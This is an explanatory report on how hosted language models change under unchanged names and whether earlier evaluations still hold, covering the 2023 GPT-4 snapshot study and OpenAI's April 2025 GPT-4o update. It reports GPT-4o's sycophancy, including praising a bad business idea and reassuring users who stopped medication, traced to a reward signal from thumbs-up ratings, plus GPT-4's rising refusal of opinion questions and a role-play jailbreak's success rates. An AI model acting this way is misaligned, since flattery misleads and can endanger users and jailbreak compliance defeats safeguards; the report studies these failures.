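# Unannounced changes to hosted language models and whether earlier assessments still hold

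## What an assessment of a hosted language model describes

A hosted language model runs on its provider's machines. People use it over a network, through an app such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The provider controls the machines and software behind these and can change what users receive without changing the model's name. An assessment of such a model, whether a benchmark, an audit, a safety evaluation or a legal conformity check, records how the service answered on the days of the test.

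Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot on a hosted model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. In January its pharmacists ask the chatbot 400 questions, judge 388 of the answers acceptable and approve it for use. In June the hospital still relies on that result. The result describes the chatbot on one date and in one configuration, meaning everything that determined its behavior in January. The hospital's file probably gives a model name and a score, so the hospital needs to know how far the name identifies the configuration. Many others face the same question. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers who want their applications to keep working, researchers who want to repeat experiments, and regulators who check compliance once and assume that the API still serves the same model.

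### From request to answer

When a patient types a question, the product applies default settings that the patient may never see before any model processes it. These defaults include which model answers and, for a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps first), how long it works. The provider sets them in its own apps and can change them within a day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several such changes to GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT, all made under the same model name. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times because users seemed to prefer faster answers, and it mistakenly lowered the Extended time too. It lowered Standard again on February 3 and restored Extended on February 4.

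The next layer is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the provider or the developer places before the user's text. The hospital writes its own, and an employee with access can rewrite it in a minute without changing the model's name. Providers also write and revise system prompts for their own apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company occasionally updates the prompt that starts every conversation in the apps for its model, Claude, but these updates do not apply to the API. Some Claude models have several dated prompts under one model name. A test through the API therefore omits the system prompt that every app user receives.

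Safeguards are measures that block, reroute or alter certain requests and answers. Developers train some into the model and run others alongside it, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen text for dangerous content. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this layering across training, deployment and later monitoring as "defence-in-depth". A provider can adjust a separate classifier without changing the model or its name.

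A router may then pass the request to a model other than the one the user picked. In October 2025 OpenAI began sending ChatGPT conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a non-reasoning model. In March 2026 it made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking. A tester who stays within the allowance and shows no signs of acute distress will not trigger either rule.

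Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before it reaches the model. The model is defined by its weights, the numbers learned in training, and uses them to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Only the provider can change the weights of a closed model. Changing them takes a training run, and the changed model usually gets a new name in the API.

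Finally, the serving stack uses the weights to produce text. It consists of the hardware, the numerical code and the rules for picking a token from the scores. The provider can change it at any time and has commercial reasons to do so. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* reports that GPT-5.2 began to run about 40% faster in the API on February 3, 2026, with the weights unchanged.

When developers publish a model's weights, many companies can run the same model on different hardware and software. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 providers on the Chinese platform AI Ping, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. The paper concludes that a model name is too coarse a unit and defines a service by eight items, including the model variant, the provider, the usable input length and the time of measurement. Its authors work for the company behind AI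 Ping, and their data cover price, speed and compatibility better than the quality of answers. The data show that services under one name differ, but not how much their answers differ.

### Capability and behavior

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning (further training on much smaller sets of examples) and feedback on its answers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 essay, uses these stages to distinguish capability, what a model can do given the right prompt, from behavior, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Pre-training takes months for the largest models, so a provider does not repeat it for a model already on sale. Fine-tuning is cheap and done regularly, and it can bring out a capability or suppress it. According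 to the essay, capability should therefore stay largely constant over a model's life while behavior varies a good deal.

Behavior can change even more easily than that. One new line in a system prompt can make the hospital's chatbot refuse every question about doses, although the model still has the same knowledge of pharmacology. That knowledge doesn't help a patient whose question is refused. The pharmacists' January score measured the chatbot's behavior, so it may no longer hold after such a change.

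The other half of the distinction has weakened since 2023. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's international report, says that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training. Scores on capability tests also depend on settings outside the weights. OpenAI described o3-pro, released in June 2025, as the same underlying model as o3, designed to think longer, and reported that it consistently beat o3 on academic tests. A provider that shortens the default thinking time may therefore lower a measured capability without retraining the model.

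### Why identical requests get different answers

Even with every layer held still, the same question can produce different answers. The first reason is deliberate. The serving stack converts the model's scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random from them. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the draw favors the leading candidates. A token whose score is one point above a rival's is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at T = 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. At temperature zero the software simply takes the top token each time. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw can send the rest of the answer elsewhere. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, follow the effect into software that acts on a model's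 output: given the same customer message, a support agent might check the account first in one run and recommend handing the case to a human in another.

Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness from a model's output, but on most services it does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the numerical code adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. This changes the last digits of the scores for possible next tokens, which can change the token chosen when the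 top two are almost tied.

Thinking Machines sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero to an open-weight model from the Qwen family and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". With code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Such code is slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds for work that ordinary code finished in 26. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that such code gives identical answers on one kind of chip but that answers can still differ between kinds, and it proposes a way around this. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*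 (2026) still described the dependence on batching as a current problem for evaluations.

These flips can change a model's score as well as its wording. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME'24, a short set of competition mathematics problems, a small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. When the researchers used a more precise number format, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared and that on MATH500 fell to 0.12 points. This matters mostly for short tests and long chains of reasoning, where one early flip can affect thousands of later tokens.

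Customers of a hosted model have little control over any of this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI has offered a seed (a number that fixes the random draws) and a "fingerprint" of the system behind an answer, while warning that identical requests may still get different answers. Hydari and Iqbal add that a seed usually cannot remove variation from the serving side. Customers cannot set the temperature on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

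One changed answer therefore does not prove that the service changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, and they take this as a hint of a silent change in infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, through a web interface, and ordinary sampling would explain the failure just as well. Totals also vary by chance. If each answer from the hospital's chatbot has a 97% chance of passing, the count typically varies by three or four, so 384 passes in June against 388 in January would not indicate a change. Behavioral drift is a measured difference in a service's answers to the same inputs at two times. It shows only across many answers, which outside monitors compare with statistical tests.

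### New versions, moved aliases and changes beneath a name

"The model changed" may refer to any of three events. In the simplest, the provider releases a new version under a new name, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. Software that specifies the older name keeps getting the older model until the provider withdraws it, so the January result is at risk only if someone applies it to the new version without checking that it still holds.

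An alias is a name that the provider may point at a newer version. The alias chat-latest follows the model in use in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it on August 6 and October 7, 2026 and tells customers to expect more. Google also points its "latest" names at each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. A label in an app's menu can likewise stay the same when the model changes. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant but kept the label. The form of a name does not reliably show whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, a version whose weights the company promises not to change.

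The third event is a change to the system behind a snapshot whose name stays the same. Anthropic keeps each snapshot's weights fixed but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behavior. Such differences may matter more to some users. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI repaired an image-encoding fault that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, without changing either model's name. If a hospital had tested either model on photographs of pill packets in the three days between its release and the repair, the results would have reflected the fault. Requesting a fixed snapshot protects users from a moved alias but not from changes like these.

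Any of these changes may be silent, meaning that it affects behavior and nobody announces it to the people who rely on the service. OpenAI announced the September repair and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. For a similar repair to GPT-5.4 in March, it wrote that no action was required. The cut to Extended thinking time in January was silent for 25 days. OpenAI had not intended the cut, so it could not give notice, and the release notes do not mention it before February 4. An announcement may also fail to reach the people who need it. The hospital's programmers may read a changelog that its pharmacists have never heard of, and the programmers' own edits to the system prompt do not appear in any provider's notes. Without an announcement, someone who notices drift can seldom tell what caused it. As Chishti and colleagues observe, new weights, a revised safety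 policy, a change in the serving system and plain randomness can all look alike from outside.

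## GPT-4 in March and June 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and by May some users were convinced that it had become worse. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) describes posts on OpenAI's forum that month from users who found GPT-4 struggling with things it had done well before. A June 3 post quoted in Futurism's *Touching Grass* compared the model to a Ferrari that had turned into an old pickup. VentureBeat's *No, OpenAI did not make GPT-4 dumber, says product leader* mentions similar complaints on Reddit. Nobody outside the company could inspect the configuration, so people guessed at the cause. Some suspected new training data or altered infrastructure, while others suspected that OpenAI had substituted smaller models to save money.

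OpenAI twice denied that GPT-4 had become worse. In early June, its employee Logan Kilpatrick wrote that the API "does not just change without us telling you" and that the models there were static. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) recorded the remark and noted that it did not cover ChatGPT, which he suspected was updated far more often. On July 13, Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, wrote that the company made each new version smarter than the last. He hypothesized that people who use a model heavily start to notice flaws they had missed.

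Kilpatrick's statement could be true and still not address most of the complaints. OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to all paying API customers only in July 2023, according to its *GPT-4 API general availability*, so before then most people would have used the model in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a report on Welinder's denial, says that people who complained often pointed to a difference between the API and ChatGPT, where OpenAI regularly adjusted the model.

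Within a week of the denial, three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published measurements that seemed to prove the users right.

### The design of the study

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and of the older, cheaper GPT-3.5. All four snapshots were available through OpenAI's API at the time. The first preprint covered four tasks, and the final version, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2024, covers eight.

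The researchers put the same questions to both snapshots at a temperature of 0.1, which kept random variation in the answers low. The main score depended on the task. It was accuracy for mathematics, the share of questions answered for opinion questions, and the share of answers that ran and passed their tests without edits for programming. For every task, the researchers also measured verbosity, which is the length of the answer in characters, and mismatch, which is the share of questions on which the two snapshots gave different final answers.

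GPT-4's main scores in the final version were these:

| Task | What the score counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems | answers accepted as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
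| Multi-step questions, using a search tool | exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles | exact matches | about 25% | 27.4% |

Random sampling cannot account for differences of this size. Chen and colleagues checked this on the opinion survey by running each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, but they differed between the two snapshots on 27%. It is harder to tell what changed, and the task that made the study famous turned out to be a poor guide to that.

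### Prime numbers and fixed guesses

In the first preprint, the mathematics task consisted of 500 questions on whether a given number, such as 17,077, was prime. The prompt was to think step by step and then answer yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Newspapers reported the GPT-4 figures. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering…*, wrote in Fortune that ChatGPT had gone from 98% to 2% on a simple math problem.

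Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, found that all 500 numbers in the questions were prime. They describe a second test in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, using 500 composite numbers (numbers with divisors other than 1 and themselves). Each was the product of two primes, lay between 1,000 and 20,000 like the original numbers, and had no factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The June snapshot of GPT-4 did well on these numbers and the March snapshot did badly. The March snapshot had almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always "composite", whatever the number. GPT-3.5's answers had shifted in the opposite direction, from "composite" to "prime".

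If a model always gives the same answer, its score depends entirely on the test set. The first two rows below show this for two imaginary models. The last two show GPT-4's results in the revised study by Chen and colleagues, which added 500 composites to the original primes.

| | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
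| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | about 70% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

GPT-4's scores on the composites can be calculated from the other two columns if its results on the primes were the same as in the preprint. For June, the breakdown of answers in the revised study confirms this. The June snapshot called 98.7% of all the numbers composite (the paper prints 99.7%, but the figures it adds are 49.9% and 48.8%). It therefore scored 51.1% on the balanced test by giving almost always the same answer, and it scored 2.4% on the earlier test because every number there was prime.

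The March result is less clear. The snapshot's 84.0% accuracy on a balanced test seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who thought all four snapshots equally bad at the task, but the added composites included easy ones. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A rule that called those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84% on 500 primes and 500 composites drawn at random from that range. The match may be a coincidence, but the published transcripts also suggest that the model was not really testing for divisors. When asked about 4,323, which is 3 × 1,441, the March snapshot wrote that dividing by 3 left a remainder, went through 16 more candidates and called the number prime. For 19,997, it listed the divisors to try and said that none worked, without trying any of them.

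The prime test is weak evidence that GPT-4 lost any skill at arithmetic, but good evidence that it stopped writing out a chain of steps before answering. Its answers averaged 638.3 characters in March and 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change. The June snapshot did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and including that instruction raised its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

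### Happy numbers

The second mathematics task is more informative, because a constant guess cannot explain both results. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 19 is happy because it leads to 82 (1 + 81), then 68 (64 + 4), then 100 (36 + 64), then 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval. The table gives accuracy with and without the request to think step by step.

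| | Without the request | With the request | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 27.0% | 83.6% | 56.6 |
| GPT-4, June | 32.0% | 35.2% | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 32.2% | 30.6% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 27.6% | 48.2% | 20.6 |

The June snapshot of GPT-4 usually answered that an interval contained exactly one happy number, which was right about a third of the time. Any other fixed answer could therefore have been right for at most about two-thirds of the intervals, so the March snapshot, which scored 83.6%, must have worked out at least some of its answers.

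When the prompt did not ask for steps, the two GPT-4 snapshots scored about the same. Their scores diverged only when the prompt asked for steps and the March snapshot supplied them. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the model's behavior had changed but the study did not show a loss of capability. Broader tests also support this view. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* lists scores of 122 for the March snapshot and 120 for the June snapshot on an index of general capability, and 92% and 90% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

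The distinction may matter little to someone with a working product. Anyone who had built a tool on the March snapshot and followed the standard advice to ask for step-by-step reasoning would have seen its accuracy on this task more than halve after the switch. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is little comfort to a frustrated user to hear that the capability still exists but now needs a different prompt.

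### Code that failed because of its wrapping

The programming task led to a similar dispute. Chen and colleagues took 50 recent problems from the "easy" category of LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against tests, and submitted the models' answers directly to the site. It accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 22% to 2%.

Although the prompt asked for the code only, the June snapshots had begun to put three quotation marks and the word "python" before the program and three more marks after it. Chat apps use these marks to display code neatly, but Python can't run a file that contains them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had marked the newer model down for formatting meant to be more helpful and had not checked whether the code was correct. The second objection is not quite right, since the website accepted only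 programs that passed its tests. But this kind of scoring gives a correct program with the added marks the same result as an incorrect program.

In the revision, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the programs again. GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, and GPT-3.5's from 46% to 48%. The test had only 50 problems, so GPT-4's gain was nine programs, and some of that may be luck. Still, there is no sign that the June model wrote worse code. Someone copying code out of a chat window would have been slightly better off in June, but most of the answers would have failed if a company's software ran them automatically.

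The multi-step questions showed the same problem in reverse. The models answered them through an agent from LangChain, a popular software framework. The agent searched Wikipedia and required each reply to be in a fixed format. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, but the March score greatly understated what the model knew. In the paper's example, the March snapshot found the right answer and the agent rejected it because the format was wrong. GPT-3.5's score on this task fell by almost nine points.

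### Refusals, opinions and instructions

Some of the largest changes were in which questions the model would answer. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly and labeled every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8. They then put each question inside a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, which asked the model to play an amoral chatbot. With this prompt, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times. A safety evaluation of GPT-4 from March would therefore have overstated the June model's risk, at least for this attack.

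The June snapshot also gave less explanation when replying to sensitive questions. Its average reply fell from more than 600 characters to about 140, and was often only an apology. It answered 22.1% of 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, down from 97.6% in March. Researchers who had used GPT-4 in the spring to study the opinions that language models express would have found that by summer it mostly declined to give any.

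On the medical exam, many answers changed even though the scores fell only slightly. GPT-4 lost 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5 lost only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed, far more than answers from the same snapshot varied on the opinion survey. The June versions corrected some old errors and made new ones. The pass rate in the earlier hospital example can therefore hold steady while the chatbot starts answering some questions about medicines differently.

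Chen and colleagues looked for a common cause and proposed that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. They tested this with simple commands that needed no special knowledge. One told the model to answer yes or no within square brackets, and GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June snapshot still put its answer in brackets but failed because it consistently capitalized the first letter. A person would hardly notice the change, but a program looking for an exact match would reject nearly every answer. Another test gave stronger evidence of a decline. When the prompt told the model not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", the March snapshot complied on 74% of the sensitive questions and the June snapshot on 19%.

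The June snapshot was about as good as the March one at adding a comma to each word, removing quotation marks or capitalizing letters when asked to do these separately. But when asked to both remove the quotation marks and add the commas, it did 24 percentage points worse. GPT-3.5 showed no consistent trend.

The explanation accounts for much of the evidence, including the missing steps and the wrapped code. It does not account for the LangChain result, where the March snapshot, rather than the June one, ignored the required format. It also leaves the cause of the change largely unexplained. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to do better on some tasks can have side effects on others. This is plausible, but only OpenAI knew what it had done between the two versions.

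### A new version, with two weeks' notice

This study compared two dated snapshots of GPT-4, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, which OpenAI listed under separate names and developers could choose between. People often cite it as proof that OpenAI secretly changed GPT-4, but it shows only differences between versions. Detecting a secret change to a single snapshot would have required testing that snapshot on two dates, as outside monitors later did.

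OpenAI did change which snapshots the aliases gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to. On June 13, 2023, its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that both names would move to the new snapshots on June 27, and called this the first update to these models. Customers who wanted more time could request the March snapshots by their full names. Confusingly, the announcement called the aliases "stable model names", although the models behind them were about to change. Some customers were unaware of the change. In the forum thread *API Usage shows GPT-4-0613 instead of GPT-4*, developers discuss why requests for one name appear in the records under another, and a reply quotes the June notice.

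OpenAI's notice gave the date of the switch but said little about its effects. OpenAI advertised a new way to connect the models to other software and described them as more steerable. The notice did not mention that GPT-4 would skip requested reasoning steps, decline opinion questions or wrap its code, though OpenAI may not have known this. A developer who read it on June 13 would have known to run new tests but not which behaviors to check. On July 20, after the study appeared, OpenAI added that most of its metrics had improved but performance on some tasks might get worse, and that its evaluation methods were imperfect. It also promised not to make changes to a pinned snapshot that would affect its outputs, and extended the availability of the March versions from September 2023 to at least June 2024. Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, but thought the lack of release notes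 might be the most important issue.

The study does not show an unannounced change to an API model, so it does not contradict Kilpatrick's statement. The complaints users posted in May and early June came before the alias moved, so the move cannot have caused them, and many concerned ChatGPT, which the study did not test. The published evidence does not show whether OpenAI altered the model in ChatGPT during those weeks or users simply grew more critical, as Welinder proposed.

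### ChatLog's repeated measurements

For *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University sent gpt-3.5-turbo the same 1,000 questions every day from March 5, 2023. The questions came from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers compared the replies with human answers by counting shared words and phrases. Over the first five weeks, the replies contained a smaller share of the wording in the human answers, but a larger share of the replies' own wording matched those answers. Tu and colleagues concluded that the model was becoming more concise.

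They also compared March scores on 20 established tests with scores that another team had published for ChatGPT in January. Eleven went up and nine went down, and 13 of the 20 moved by less than five points. Chen and colleagues, citing this work, likewise describe most of its shifts as below 5%. The larger shifts call for caution. Accuracy on WNLI, a test of sentence comprehension, fell from 81.69% to 71.83%, which corresponds to a drop from 58 to 51 correct answers out of 71. OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT's model through the API until March, so the January scores must have been obtained another way, which may explain some of the difference.

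The effect on other people's tools was sometimes larger. Tu and colleagues tested programs that try to tell ChatGPT's writing from a person's. One method identified 98.5% of texts correctly when the ChatGPT samples were from before January 18, but 77.6% when they were from March and April. Another, a language model trained for the purpose, fell from 99.2% to 96.2%.

A later version of ChatLog extends the record to September 2023 and reports two abrupt shifts in the daily answers, on March 24 and June 28. The second came a day after OpenAI moved the alias, so the method evidently detects a real change of version. The first is harder to explain, because OpenAI had announced no update for March and said in June that there had been no earlier ones. OpenAI may have changed its serving stack, or the Tsinghua group may have changed how it collected the answers. This is the only result from 2023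 that casts some doubt on the claim that the API's models were static, and it concerns a single date and an alias, not a pinned snapshot.

Nobody can now repeat these experiments. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down both GPT-3.5 snapshots on September 13, 2024 and the March snapshot of GPT-4 on March 26, 2026. It scheduled the June snapshot, to which the name gpt-4 still pointed, for shutdown on October 23, 2026, and a November edition of the list no longer includes it among the models awaiting retirement. Chen and colleagues released the answers they had collected, so other researchers can still score those answers in new ways, as Narayanan and Kapoor did with the reasoning about 19,997. Narayanan and Kapoor then asked the models 500 new questions, which is no longer possible.

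## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it began praising almost anything people told it. Willison (2025) quotes its reply to a user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. The model called the idea genius and, according to the user, recommended investing $30,000. Users noticed the change within days, and OpenAI confirmed it, reversed it and explained in some detail how it had happened, whereas in 2023 nobody outside OpenAI could establish whether the model in ChatGPT had changed.

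Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, meaning that a model tries to please the user at the expense of honesty. It can cause harm. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* mentions people who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and received reassurance, which the pharmacists in the hospital example would have marked as a failure.

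### Five days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, reports that the company began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. In its release note, OpenAI said that GPT-4o was now better at choosing when to save memories and at solving science and mathematics problems, and that it had "subtle changes" in the way it responded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify.

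By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. Willison published both versions. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the original prompt, but the company later said that the line about vibes was not the cause. The AI newsletter Interconnects (2025) pointed out that the update had also included new weights.

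On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first and paying users got it on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old weights, the new weights with the original prompt, and the new weights with the revised prompt. Results from testing ChatGPT on Saturday would have been out of date by Wednesday.

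It is unclear how much the revised prompt achieved on its own. OpenAI says the prompt quickly reduced much of the harm. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, doubted that prompting could easily undo a tendency that training had put into the weights. Tests of newer models suggest that a prompt can greatly reduce sycophancy but can also make the opposite failure more common. *FIGS* (2026) measured sycophancy in eight models over conversations of several turns. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the time with an ordinary system prompt and 3.1% with one that told it to put accuracy first. But the share of conversations in which it was cold or paternalistic rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

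Reports also conflict on whether the update reached developers. Neowin wrote that it was not yet available through the API, while The Decoder wrote that the alias chatgpt-4o-latest still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT.

### How the training went wrong

OpenAI trains each update in two steps. It first fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the training system scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from reward signals. One might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and another whether users like it. How much each signal counts relative to the others shapes how the finished model behaves.

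The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and user approval. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

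| Weight on user approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If one change moves 20% of the weight to approval, the frank answer still scores higher. If a second change does the same, the flattering answer scores higher, although testing either change alone would have revealed no problem. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

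Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a risky reward signal because the person who rates the answer also wrote the question. Interconnects says this is probably a source of sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI's two statements leave some doubt about how new this signal was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter statement, published on April 29, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models. Three days later, OpenAI said the update had introduced the data as an additional signal. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first use of the data as a reward, because OpenAI had collected it for years. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had earlier used the data in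 some other way. Outsiders cannot check this, and the whole explanation depends on OpenAI's own analysis.

### What the checks before release found

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on an update before releasing it, and only one of them gave any warning.

In offline evaluations, OpenAI tested the new model on fixed sets of questions covering subjects such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. It almost certainly knew of the risk, since its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT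 users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Adler, who formerly led OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, says in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to stop a launch. A model that encourages a well-meaning user's bad idea could pass all of these tests.

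In a small A/B test, OpenAI gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of people who still have the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the winning version was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. This was weak evidence of quality, because the test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings. The test was also too short to show how people would feel after weeks of flattery, and OpenAI conceded on April 29 that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

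The warning came from staff who spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the testers had identified the problem before release, and OpenAI's account understates how clear the warning was.

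OpenAI had good scores and satisfied users when it launched the update, despite the subjective unease of a few experts. It later called the launch "the wrong call".

### Safety results for an earlier GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is a long safety assessment of the model as it was in 2024. It was published on August 8 of that year, about three months after the launch. More than 100 outside testers had worked with various versions of the model between March and June. The card covers voice imitation, refusals of harmful requests and four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, persuasion and autonomous action. OpenAI rated the overall risk as medium because of the model's persuasiveness in text.

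The card does not include flattery in its list of observed risks or its four severe-risk categories. The nearest topic it covers is emotional reliance. Some early users had addressed the model as if they had a bond with it, saying things such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that these cases appeared benign and that it intended to study the matter further.

OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between the model's launch and May 2025, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Its release notes list six general updates, so the count of five may leave out the update it withdrew.

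| Date | What OpenAI told users about the update |
|---|---|
| August 12, 2024 | Users tend to prefer it; no specific changes given |
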